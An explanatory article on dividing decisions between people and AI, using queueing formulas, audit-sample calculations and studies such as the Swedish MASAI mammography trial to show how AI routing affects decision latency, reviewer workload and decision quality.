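# Dividing decisions between people and AI: effects on decision time compared with full human review

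## What decision latency is and how work is divided between people and AI

Decision latency is the time from when a case is ready for a decision until the decision takes effect. Many organisations decide cases one at a time, such as permit applications at an immigration office, scans at a hospital, or code changes at a software company. When a person has to review every case, each case waits until that person gets to it, and the wait is often much longer than the review. Organisations have tried to shorten decision latency by giving AI some of the cases, one stage of each case, or the job of sorting the queue. Whether this helps depends on what was causing the delay and whether the decisions stay as good.

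### Where the time goes

In an invented example, an application for a work permit is complete on a Monday and joins the queue. Twenty working days later, an officer reads it for 30 minutes and drafts an approval. A supervisor notices that the officer has misread a bank statement and sends the file back. After four more days, the officer spends 15 minutes correcting the mistake. Printing and posting the permit takes another two days.

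Decision latency here is a little over 26 working days, of which the officer spent 45 minutes working on the file. Nearly all the rest was waiting: 20 days in the first queue, four because of rework, and two in the later stages. A tool that halved the officer's reading time would directly save this applicant about 22 minutes. It might indirectly save days if officers used the extra time to shorten the queue. The number of days would depend on how overloaded the office already was.

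For the applicant, the process takes longer. Suppose it took 30 working days to gather the documents before applying, and another 10 after the permit arrived to move and start the job. That gives five measures, which people often mix up.

| Measure | What it counts | In the permit example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision latency | Elapsed time from a case being ready until its decision takes effect | About 26 working days |
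| Review time | Time a person actively spends on the case | 45 minutes |
| Reviewer workload | Total human work a caseload needs, in readings or hours | 75 hours for 100 such files |
| Throughput | Cases the office finishes in a given period | 100 a day, if 100 arrive and the office keeps pace |
| End-to-end time | Time from the start of the whole process to the outcome that matters | About 66 working days |

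Any of these measures can improve while another stays the same. If software moves the ten most urgent files in every hundred to the front, those ten might wait one day instead of 20. The other ninety would then wait about 22 days, so the average wait would not change, and neither would the officers' workload or throughput. If two officers read every file and software takes over the second reading, the number of human readings halves, but applicants may notice no difference if the office posts its permits in one batch every Friday. If the office eliminated the first 20-day wait, decision latency would fall by about three quarters, but end-to-end time would fall by less than a third.

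A reduction in the number of readings due to AI measures the change in reviewer workload. It may well lead to shorter waits, but confirming that requires measuring the waits.

### What full human review means

The usual baseline is full human review, in which one person, or two where that is standard, examines and decides each case. This baseline is less solid than it sounds.

Two readers catch more bad cases than one. If each misses one bad case in five, and their misses are unrelated, only one bad case in 25 gets past both (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Real misses are related, because a case that is hard for one reader tends to be hard for the other, so the second reader adds less than this calculation suggests. Still, removing one of two readers does much less harm than removing the only one.

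At the other extreme, a person formally makes the decision but clicks "approve" without really looking, a habit that long runs of requests encourage. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft on how banks should document what their AI agents may do, write that a bank cannot claim that people control an agent's actions if "the approval logs show reflexive acceptance". The same software could look pointless or impressive depending on the quality of the human review it is compared with. AI can save almost no time when the baseline is a hurried click. It can save a lot when the baseline is two careful specialists, but it then has a much higher standard to meet.

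### Ways of dividing the work

Role allocation is the rule that says which cases, or which stages of a case, AI decides and which ones people decide.

Under delegation, AI decides some cases, or one stage of them, and no person checks the decision before it takes effect. The permit office might let software approve simple renewals and send everything else to officers. Typically a model gives each case a risk or confidence score, and the routing threshold is the score at which a case passes from AI to a person. The automated share is the fraction of cases that get no human review. Hsu and colleagues give two examples from finance. A trade-surveillance agent closes low-scoring alerts, records its reasons, and escalates any alert that involves a restricted security or an unknown pattern. A card-fraud system accepts or declines payments within milliseconds under rules the bank set beforehand.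 Delegation can eliminate the wait for a reviewer, but its particular risk is a wrong clearance, which is a case that AI lets through but careful review would have stopped.

In reader replacement, AI takes the place of one reviewer on some or all cases. This is possible only where several people normally review a case. Each case still has to wait for a person to read it, and the most dependable saving is in reviewer workload.

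With reordering, people make every decision and AI sets the order of the queue. If the software wrongly puts a file at the back, the file waits longer than it should, but an officer eventually sees it.

All of these differ from assistance, where AI gives advice and a person decides every case. In their survey of experiments, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe assistance as AI offering a prediction or recommendation that people can follow or ignore. AI can also do much of the preparation, but the case still has to wait for a person. Hsu and colleagues describe a loan agent that pulls the credit history, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses for a person's approval before each change to the bank's records.

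Researchers have run more experiments on assistance than on delegation, but the findings on assistance do not carry over easily to delegation; Lai and colleagues deliberately left studies of automation out of their survey. Keeping a person in the process to decide with AI advice takes time and does not reliably improve decisions. *HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026), a framework for dividing work between people and AI, cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially on decision tasks.

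### Measuring whether the decisions are as good

An office could cut its decision latency to almost zero by approving everything, so every measure of time needs to be paired with a measure of quality. Each of the common quality measures leaves something out.

A system can err by letting through a case it should have stopped or by stopping a case it should have let through, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications deserve refusal. Approving every application would be 99% accurate. If software clears 6,000 applications, including 12 of those 100, then 0.2% of its clearances are wrong, but it has let through 12% of the applications that should have been refused. A report that gives only the first figure will make the system look much better. Error rates also don't reflect how serious each error is, and measuring them requires knowing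 the right answer, which is difficult when nobody has reviewed the case.

One remedy is an audit sample, a set of cases that the office picks at random for full human review to measure how good the automated decisions are. The sample must be large if errors are rare. If the office in this example audited 300 of the 6,000 clearances, it would more often than not find none of the 12 mistakes.

Non-inferiority is a trial result showing that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose officers let through 10% of bad applications and the trial's designers set a margin of three percentage points. The new method passes if the trial can rule out, allowing for chance, that it lets through 13% or more. If *p* is the share of bad applications let through, the upper end of the confidence interval for *p*(new) − *p*(old) must be below the margin. This test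 is sensible when the new method's main advantage is speed. But the designers choose the margin, and a slightly worse method can pass. If the old method was poor, the result shows only that the new one is not much worse.

Later harm is closer to what people care about, such as a cancer that surfaces after a clear scan, a software fault that reaches users, or a ruling that a higher court overturns. It takes months or years to appear and is often too rare for a small study to detect. Figures on later harm also miss wrongful refusals, because refused applicants never get the chance to show that the decision was a mistake. An office that refuses far too many people can therefore have excellent figures.

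Agreement with human decisions is the easiest measure to obtain, because the office already has a record of those decisions, but it is also the most likely to mislead. Suppose officers decide 90% of applications correctly. Software that never makes a mistake would agree with them only 90% of the time, so a test of agreement would rank it below software that copies all their decisions, including the mistakes. Agreement is even weaker evidence when reviewers see the AI's answer before giving their own, because people tend to accept such advice even when it is wrong.

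Correctness is also hard to compare across studies. Lai and colleagues found that experiments on predicting reoffending define reoffending differently. Several count any new arrest within two years, some count only arrests for violent crime, and others include failing to appear in court. The same prediction about the same defendant can therefore be right in one study and wrong in another.

### From the Fitts list to HAAS

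Research on dividing work between people and machines began in air traffic control. Psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), which listed what each did better. People were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at fast and forceful responses, routine work, brief storage followed by complete erasure, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, and several items on the human side are now out of date. Their doubts about people monitoring automatic equipment have held up better. They thought people did this poorly because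 they grow bored and inattentive, and suggested that machines should monitor people instead. Critics have since called the list static and said it ignores the organisation around the work, and some reject the idea that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend it as a simple theory that captures the main regularity, which is that people automate a function when the machine does it better.

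Later researchers replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale running from full human control to full computer control. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) also divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, so people can delegate one stage of a decision and keep the rest. In the permit office, software might collect the records and score the risk without human involvement, then print the permit after an officer makes the decision. They also stressed that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking over some of their tasks. There is some doubt about how well such models predict behaviour outside the laboratory. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree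 with the criticism that the models may not describe what operators of complex systems actually do.

HAAS is a recent descendant of both ideas. It has five modes of working: the person alone, the person leading with AI help, the two as equals, AI leading with a person validating the result, and AI alone. To judge which tasks suit AI, Pelechano and colleagues score each on a scale from 0 to 1 for repetitiveness (*r*), technical depth (*t*), creativity (*c*), ambiguity (*a*) and human interaction (*h*), and combine the scores:

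AI affinity = 0.35*r* + 0.25*t* + 0.20(1 − *c*) + 0.10(1 − *a*) + 0.10(1 − *h*)

Interviewing a client about requirements scores 0.23 and writing boilerplate code scores 0.76. This scoring is recognisably the Fitts list with weights added. The order of operations is newer. Fixed rules apply first and can, for instance, reserve regulatory reviews for people. A learning algorithm then chooses among the modes the rules still permit, using feedback on quality, time, cost and the worker's well-being.

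Pelechano and colleagues tested rules at five levels of strictness in simulated software and manufacturing work. With no rules, AI handled 55.5% of the software tasks alone and a work cycle took 23.1 hours. Under the strictest rules, it handled none alone and the cycle took 26.9 hours. In manufacturing, however, the second-strictest setting was the fastest, at 23.6 hours compared with 24.8 with no rules, and the simulated worker was less tired. Across eight scenarios, no rules gave the lowest cost in four and the second-strictest setting did in the other four, so the paper does not recommend a single level of control.

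These results come from a model that makes many assumptions. AI working alone was faster than every mixed arrangement, but in software the simulated person working alone scored 0.17 for quality against the AI's 0.51. If that gap is unrealistic, the ranking may be wrong too. The settings for fatigue, trust and loss of skill are plausible defaults that nobody has measured in a workplace. A more basic limit for decision latency is that the simulation pairs one person with one AI and calculates time from the length and complexity of each task. It leaves out the time files spend waiting for a busy officer, which made up most of the permit applicant's 26 days.

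## How sending cases to AI changes waiting time

When AI decides some of an office's cases, those cases skip the human queue, which shortens the queue for the rest. The shorter queue can reduce waiting time more than the skipping does. How much it helps depends on which cases stay with people and what the office does with the hours it saves.

### Two speeds and one average

Suppose AI examines every case first, which takes a time *L*. It decides a share *p* of the cases (the automated share) and passes the rest to people. Those cases need a further time *W* on the human path. Then

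mean latency = *p*·*L* + (1 − *p*)·(*L* + *W*)

This simplifies to *L* + (1 − *p*)·*W*. AI typically takes seconds or minutes, so nearly all of the mean time comes from cases that go to people.

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, use this formula to explain the results of deploying AI agents to check the identities of consumer credit applicants. Previously, staff and fixed rules handled about 100 cases a day, with a median time of two to three days. Afterwards, about four in five cases finished the same day, and the rest went to reviewers and finished within a week. A chart of such times has two humps, one near *L* and one near *L* + *W*, with little in between.

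The mean waiting time falls between the distribution's two peaks. Suppose the AI path takes a quarter of a day and the human path adds five days. If AI decides 80% of cases (*p* = 0.8), the mean is 1.25 days, a wait that almost no applicant has. That is about half the old median, yet one applicant in five now waits roughly twice the old median. The median is even less informative, because once AI decides more than half the cases, it only measures the speed of the AI path. To track slow cases, an office has to report them separately, for instance as the time within which 95% of cases finish.

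Unusual applicants also waited longest, so the slow fifth was not a random sample. The model that Guda and colleagues used received only certain fields extracted from each document, and any case that depended on other information went to a person.

Guda and colleagues observed the deployment times, but they gave only rounded before-and-after figures and had no control group. They derived the formula separately and did not fit it to measured values. The formula also treats *W* as fixed, so raising *p* moves cases from the slow group to the fast one without making the remaining slow cases any faster. In practice, *W* depends on how busy the reviewers are.

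### Adding a queue

Take an office with one officer. Nine cases an hour arrive at random, and each takes six minutes on average, so the officer is busy for 54 minutes of every hour. It looks as though there is time to spare, but cases arrive in bunches and some run long, and the officer cannot save up the idle minutes of a quiet spell for the next rush. If review times are exponential, meaning that most are shorter than average and a few are much longer, queueing theory gives a simple result:

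time on the human path = *S* / (1 − *ρ*)

Here *S* is the average review time and *ρ* is the share of time the officer is busy. With *S* at six minutes and *ρ* at 0.9, a case takes 60 minutes on average, including 54 minutes of waiting.

Now let AI spend one minute on every case and decide half of them. The table shows three versions of what happens next.

| Arrangement | Cases an hour for the officer | Minutes per case | Share of time busy | Mean on the human path | Mean over all cases |
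|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides everything | 9 | 6 | 90% | 60 min | 60 min |
| AI decides a typical half | 4.5 | 6 | 45% | 10.9 min | 6.5 min |
| AI decides the easy half | 4.5 | 10 | 75% | 40 min | 21 min |
| Same, with reviewer hours cut by a sixth | 4.5 | 12 | 90% | 120 min | 61 min |

In the second row, sending half the cases to AI cuts the mean time by almost 90%. The cases that still need the officer finish more than five times faster, because the officer is free more than half the time.

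AI would normally take the easy cases, though. Suppose the easy half need two minutes each and the hard half need ten, so the average is still six. The officer is then busy 75% of the time, and the mean over all cases is 21 minutes. That is still a large gain, but smaller than one might expect from automating half the cases.

The last row shows the effect of then cutting reviewer hours by a sixth, which is equivalent to each ten-minute review taking 12 minutes. The officer is 90% busy again and the mean is back to about an hour, so the staff cut has cancelled the gain in average speed. Half the cases now take one minute, while the hard cases that make up the other half average two hours. One case in 20 now takes more than four and a half hours, compared with more than three before AI.

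These figures come from a model with one officer, steady random arrivals and first-come, first-served order. In the last two rows, comparison with the 60-minute baseline slightly understates the benefit of AI, because a mix of two-minute and ten-minute cases varies more than the exponential assumption allows. With that mix, the officer working alone would average about 84 minutes. A case decided faster may also just wait in another queue, as happened with chest X-rays in England.

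The formula has no answer when work arrives faster than people can do it, because the queue then grows without limit. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive the smallest share of cases that must go through AI to stop the growth:

critical share = (*λτ*<sub>H</sub> − *C*) / (*λ*(*τ*<sub>H</sub> − *τ*<sub>A</sub>))

In this expression, *λ* is the arrival rate, *C* is the reviewers' capacity, and *τ*<sub>H</sub> and *τ*<sub>A</sub> are the human time a case needs without and with AI. If 12 cases arrive an hour and each needs six minutes, reviewers have 72 minutes of work for every 60 available. If a case that goes through AI still needs two minutes of human time, more than a quarter of cases must go through AI for reviewers to keep up. If it needs five minutes, no share is enough. The formula does not include the AI's own processing time.

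### Why the automated share overstates the labour saved

In the third row of the table, AI decided half the cases but removed only a sixth of the work, because the easy half took up only two of every 12 minutes of work. Cutting reviewer hours by a sixth therefore undid the gain. If a manager assumed that automating 50% of cases saved 50% of the labour, and halved the hours, the officer would have 45 minutes of work for every 30 minutes available.

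*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which people keep 20% of cases, and those cases used to take twice the average time, so they accounted for 40% of the original labour. If they also take 50% longer than before, perhaps because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the AI did, they use 60% of the original hours. Checking the automated cases, correcting mistakes and maintaining the system add further hours.

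In another of Canale's examples, an organisation has the equivalent of 140 full-time reviewers before automation. Afterwards, people keep about 23% of cases, and the organisation needs between 44 and 169 full-time staff, depending on the assumptions about effort, rework and support. These calculations are accounting identities with invented numbers, so they cannot show what usually happens, but they show that the share of cases automated does not by itself determine whether total work rises or falls.

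The effect of AI on human work also depends on the number of cases. In another invented example, a type of review that comes up only five times a month needs 120 hours of human work without AI and 174 with it, because 66 hours of monthly support are spread over so few cases. With AI, a common type on the same system needs about a third of its original hours.

Canale also measured how often AI can take a case through several reviews in a row. He ran three language models on 300 synthetic corporate projects, each of which had to pass a series of specialist reviews. The best model met the required standard in 95% of individual reviews, but met it in every review for only 77% of projects. For the weakest model, the figures were 74% and 25%. An ordinary rule-based program, given the same rules and structured facts, passed all 1,700 reviews. If every case with a failed review goes to a person,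 the share of cases that avoid the human queue can be far below the success rate for individual reviews.

### Rework and hurried checking

AI can also lengthen queues when people still review its output. Bartolucci and Vivo model an arrangement in which AI drafts and a person checks, which is assistance rather than delegation. Some errors get past the check and come back later as repair work. The average human time per task may fall, but the times become more uneven, and uneven work makes for longer queues. A standard result in queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, puts this precisely:

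wait before work starts = [*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)] × [(1 + *c*²) / 2] × *S*

The new term, *c*², is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its mean. Exponentially distributed review times have a *c*² of 1, which makes the middle factor equal to 1 and gives the 54-minute wait in the example above.

In their illustration, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation (*c*² = 0.10). With AI, checking takes half an hour, but 15% of tasks come back and need repairs averaging a little over two hours. The mean time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while *c*² rises to 1.25. If tasks arrive at half the rate the team could handle by hand, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. AI shortens the average wait only when the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time working by hand.

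The wait in this formula ends when someone starts on the task. Decision latency also includes the time spent working on it, which brings the total to about 93 minutes under both arrangements. So at half load, saving 15% of human time does not reduce latency. At 90% load, AI cuts the wait from about five hours to three. Bartolucci and Vivo derived these results and illustrated them with simulated review times; they did not measure any team.

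They also derive how a sensible reviewer would respond to a long queue. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so the reviewer should check a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above

(cost of a minute's delay to the queue) / (effectiveness of checking × cost of a missed error)

As the queue gets longer, this cut-off rises and the reviewer approves more drafts without checking them. In one calculation, risky drafts become more common and the cut-off rises from about 11% to 33%, so a draft with a 30% chance of error, which would have been checked before, is now approved unchecked. The reflexive approvals that Hsu and colleagues warned about can therefore be a reasonable response to overload rather than a result of laziness or boredom. Less checking also keeps the queue shorter, so an office that tracks only its waiting times may have little warning that checking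 has declined.

Another common design uses a second AI to screen out bad work before it reaches the reviewers. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) studies this for organisations in which AI produces the work and people must approve all of it. The screener can send work back to be redone, but it cannot give final approval. In the paper's main numerical example, 30 of every 100 outputs are wrong. The screener rejects 24 of those 30, along with seven good ones. Reviewers then see 69 outputs instead of 100, and 91% of them are right instead of 70%. However, the AI has to redo 31 outputs, including the seven that were already right.

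Whether screening helps depends on whether the reviewers or the AI producing the work is the bottleneck. In the same example, the AI can produce 100 outputs an hour and each reviewer can check ten. With six reviewers or fewer, the reviewers are the bottleneck and everything should go through the screener. With more than about seven, the AI producing the work is the bottleneck. The organisation should then screen less, even if the screener has spare capacity, because redoing good work leaves the AI less time for new work. With ten reviewers, people can check everything and screening only slows the process. Even a highly accurate screener could therefore slow down an office with enough reviewers, while a mediocre one could help an office with too few.

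Lin and Zhang derived these thresholds and illustrated them numerically. The thresholds maximise throughput (tasks finished per hour) rather than minimise latency. Lin and Zhang also assume that human reviewers never make mistakes, and under that assumption no division of the work could lower quality.

### Which cases AI should decide

The allocation rule that follows from all this is to automate a case when the expected cost of AI error is less than the expected cost of human error plus the costs of review and delay:

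*e*<sub>AI</sub>·*K* < *e*<sub>H</sub>·*K* + review cost + delay cost

Here *e*<sub>AI</sub> and *e*<sub>H</sub> are the chances that AI and a person get this kind of case wrong, and *K* is the harm the mistake does. Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals usually do different amounts of harm, so an office may find that it should let AI approve some cases but refuse none. A later section describes a similar policy for fact-checking.

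The delay caused by an extra case is easy to underestimate because it includes the delay to other cases. In the starting queue, with the officer 90% busy, one extra case adds ten hours of waiting in total, one hour for itself and nine spread across other cases. When the officer is only 45% busy with six-minute cases, an extra case adds about 20 minutes. Automating the first cases therefore reduces waiting far more than automating later ones. As the queue shortens, the delay term in the rule shrinks, so the rule allows less AI error.

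An office that followed the rule literally would also accept more AI mistakes during busy periods. That may be right for requests where waiting does real harm. For other requests, an office might reasonably set a limit on AI errors that applies however long the queue gets.

The rule can improve quality as well as speed. Suppose people make mistakes on 1.33% of the easy cases, which are 60% of the total, and on 3% of the hard ones, for an overall error rate of 2%. If AI decides the easy cases and makes mistakes on 1% of them, the overall error rate falls to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8%. This assumes that people do as well on the hard cases as they did before.

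AI's error rate has to be compared with people's error rate on the same cases. If people get 2% of all cases wrong but only 1.33% of the easy ones, giving the easy cases to an AI that gets 1.5% of them wrong would raise the overall error rate to 2.1%. Offices may be tempted to compare the AI with people's overall error rate because they often know that rate but seldom know the rate for easy cases.

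*Optimal Integration*, a theoretical paper on decisions made in several layers, derives a rule for who should have the last word when both AI and a person examine a case. Each layer corrects some errors and adds new ones, and the layer with the best ratio of corrections to new errors should go last, whether it is AI or a person. Suppose 10% of cases start out wrong. One reviewer corrects 80% of errors but spoils 2% of good decisions, while another corrects only 50% but spoils 0.5%. Ending with the second reviewer leaves 2.4% of cases wrong, and ending with the first leaves 3.0%, so the second should go last despite catching fewer errors.

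### How good the human reviewers are assumed to be

To set a routing threshold, an office needs to know how accurate its reviewers are on the cases they will receive. It often assumes a figure, and the assumption largely determines how much review it thinks it needs. If *a* is the accuracy of the decisions AI makes alone, *h* is the reviewers' accuracy and *Y* is the target, the share of cases that must go to people is

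review share = (*Y* − *a*) / (*h* − *a*)

Suppose AI is right on 80% of the cases it decides and the target is 85%. If reviewers are right 95% of the time, a third of cases need review. At 90% it is half, and at 86% it is more than four-fifths. If reviewers are right less than 85% of the time, no amount of review reaches the target. (This keeps *a* fixed for simplicity. It normally rises as the office sends more of the doubtful cases to people.)

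*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to real AI output. The study ran 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician. No clinicians took part in the test, and the study assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time.

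GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% accuracy with statistical confidence required human review of 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5. The difference came from how well each system's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five distinct confidence values, and the procedure found no workable threshold short of sending every case to a person.

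Sending about ten percentage points more cases to human review can increase waiting time by a much larger proportion. If 20 cases arrived each hour and one officer needed six minutes for each case sent to human review, those cases would take about 15 minutes if 29.6% were sent and 28 minutes if 39.2% were.

The assumed human accuracy of 90% also limited every arrangement in the study to at most 90% reliability. To reach a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. Chatrath and colleagues also report the lowest human accuracy at which each arrangement would still pass, which was 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. An office can compare those figures with the accuracy of its own reviewers.

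Assuming that reviewers are always 90% accurate is probably too simple, as the paper acknowledges. They receive the cases that AI found doubtful, which may be harder for people too. If Bartolucci and Vivo are right about congestion, reviewers will also be least accurate when the queue is longest.

### Audit evidence for a threshold

The part of the rule that sends cases to AI also needs evidence, and that evidence goes out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks when a payments company has enough evidence to let software approve transactions without review. The company audits a sample of transactions and allows automatic approval below a given risk score only if the results support it.

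If the auditors find no errors at all, the smallest sufficient sample is

*n* = ln *δ* / ln(1 − (*α* − *d*)), rounded up

where *α* is the highest acceptable error rate, *δ* is the accepted chance of being wrong about it, and *d* is an allowance for how much worse things may have become since the audited cases. For a 2% limit, 95% confidence and no allowance, 149 clean audits are enough. If half the limit goes to the allowance, it takes 299. A limit of 0.1% with no allowance needs 2,995. Testing many possible thresholds at once raises all of these numbers, and so does finding any errors.

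The allowance is unavoidable because, as Deng proves, past audits cannot guarantee anything about today's error rate without some assumption about how fast it can change. The problem is worse for fraud, because a company may learn that a payment was fraudulent only weeks later, when the customer disputes it.

Deng tested the method on real past transactions with simulated audits. The test on online payments used a 2% limit, a 10% audit rate and a three-day delay in learning outcomes. Software could approve 84% of these transactions if the company assumed no change over time, but only 5% if the company allowed for the error rate rising by 0.05 percentage points a day. For Bitcoin transactions, with 20% audited, the automated share fell from 75% when outcomes were known immediately to 42% when they were known seven time steps late.

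More auditing can add to reviewers' workload, because they often do the audits too. For the online payments, people had to look at 27.0% of transactions in total when the audit rate was 5%. At 10%, the total fell to 23.2% because better evidence allowed more automatic approvals. At audit rates of 20% and 30%, it rose to 29.5% and 37.6% because the audits themselves added so much work. The best rate differed for other kinds of transaction.

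Deng counts reviews and leaves out queues, but the earlier example of the officer illustrates how audits could lengthen waits. Suppose AI decides the easy half of cases and the officer later audits a tenth of those decisions, spending ten minutes on each. The officer goes from 75% busy to about 83%, and the average time for a hard case rises from 40 minutes to 57. Leaving the audits for quiet hours would avoid most of that delay, but the evidence would be older by the time the office used it.

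## Breast cancer screening in Sweden: AI decides how many radiologists read

Much of the evidence on routing cases between AI and people comes from models with assumed figures. A randomised trial of breast cancer screening in more than 100,000 women provides actual measurements, although it measured the amount of work rather than time.

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 to 24 months. Two radiologists read each mammogram, as European guidelines recommend, and either clear the woman or recall her for further tests. They can refer difficult scans to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. More than 99 in 100 women screened do not have cancer, so most second readings only confirm that a scan shows no cancer. Still, double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, according to a meta-analysis cited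 in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). Many countries struggle to sustain double reading because they have too few breast radiologists.

### How the trial divided the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Software called Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. The maker had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of scans at each score, but in the trial only 7.2% scored 10. AI therefore replaced the second reader for about 92% of women. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the automated share was zero.

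Radiologists could also see the software's risk score while reading, and for scores of 8 and above, the software could mark suspicious areas on the image. They were instructed to read the scan without the marks first and then switch them on. For the 1% of scans rated highest risk, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the alarm was obviously false. They recalled only 39% of this group.

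Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, half to AI-supported reading and half to double reading without AI. It had no exclusion criteria and only 172 women declined, so the participants closely resembled the ordinary screening population. Sixteen radiologists at one unit in Malmö read all the scans. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read. They knew which group they were reading, but the women did not know their own group.

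### Fewer readings and more cancers found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the readings and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the cancers found later.

| Measure | What it counts | With AI | Double reading |
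|---|---|---|---|
| Screen readings | Each reading by a radiologist, including at consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus rate | Share of women whose scans went to a consensus meeting | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Recall rate | Share of women called back for further tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancer rate | Cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
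| Sensitivity | Cancers found at screening as a share of those plus interval cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, a reduction largely determined by the designers' choice of routing threshold. Giving 92% of women one reading instead of two removes 46% of the readings, and the consensus meetings make the reduction slightly smaller. The effect on the decisions was not known in advance.

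Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group (338 compared with 262), with almost the same number of false alarms (772 compared with 765). Using fewer readers cannot by itself explain the increase, so the AI's scores and marks presumably helped. But the trial introduced the scores, the marks and single reading together, so it cannot separate their effects. The results are therefore not evidence that one radiologist without AI's help would do as well as two.

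### What the non-inferiority result means

The interval cancer rate was the trial's main measure because these cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. According to studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 20–30% of them already looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram. Many of the others probably grew too late for any reader to catch.

The designers decided in advance that, given the work saved, they would accept up to 20% more interval cancers. At the control group's rate, that is one extra interval cancer for about every 2,800 women screened. The AI group had 0.88 times the control group's rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The new method passed because the upper end of that interval was just below the limit of 1.20.

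The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so an increase of more than 18% is unlikely, but the result does not establish a decrease. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. However, the difference, about 82 women compared with 93, could easily be due to chance. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers as acknowledging that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

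The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer but also needs careful interpretation. Adding interval cancers to those found at screening gives about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although random assignment should have put roughly the same number of tumours in each. Some of the extra 65 may be due to chance. Others are probably tumours that AI helped radiologists find early and that will turn up in the control group at a later screening. Still others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused trouble. Finding such tumours raises sensitivity but exposes women to needless treatment. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. These are the most prone to overdiagnosis, although detection of the lowest-grade kind did not increase.

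Miranda Gómez also points out that MASAI tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and that its radiologists were fairly experienced. Only those with more than two years of experience could read alone.

### From saved readings to saved time

MASAI measured reviewer workload, but not how long women waited for their results or how many hours radiologists spent reading. Lång and colleagues write that "the actual time saved was not measured." Assuming 50 readings an hour, they estimate that one radiologist would have needed 4.6 months less to read the scans of about 40,000 women with AI than with double reading.

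A radiologist still had to read every mammogram, so results could arrive sooner only if the reading queue got shorter. The software flagged the riskiest 1% so that radiologists could read those first, but the trial reported no times for them. Hospitals in San Francisco and Chicago have gone further, using AI scores to arrange same-day follow-up.

Reading times from Germany suggest that MASAI's 44% reduction in readings saved less than 44% of the reading time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study, in which two radiologists still read each scan and either or both could use AI. Software from Vara tagged 57% of scans as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged normal and 67 seconds on the rest. At those speeds, skipping the normal scans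 would remove 57% of the readings but only about 43% of the reading time. Most of the second readings that MASAI removed were also of low-risk scans, which tend to be quick to read. The remaining radiologist might also read more slowly without a colleague as backup.

PRAIM cannot show whether AI made reading faster, because the researchers could record reading times only in the AI group. Its evidence on quality is also weaker than MASAI's. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't, but they chose when to use it. Some read the scans the AI had tagged as normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first had no synchronised zoom. This put more of the women with cancer in the control group, and the reported rates depend on a statistical correction for it.

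In Germany, screening for a woman without cancer is typically complete within two weeks. Two readings of about a minute each take up very little of that time.

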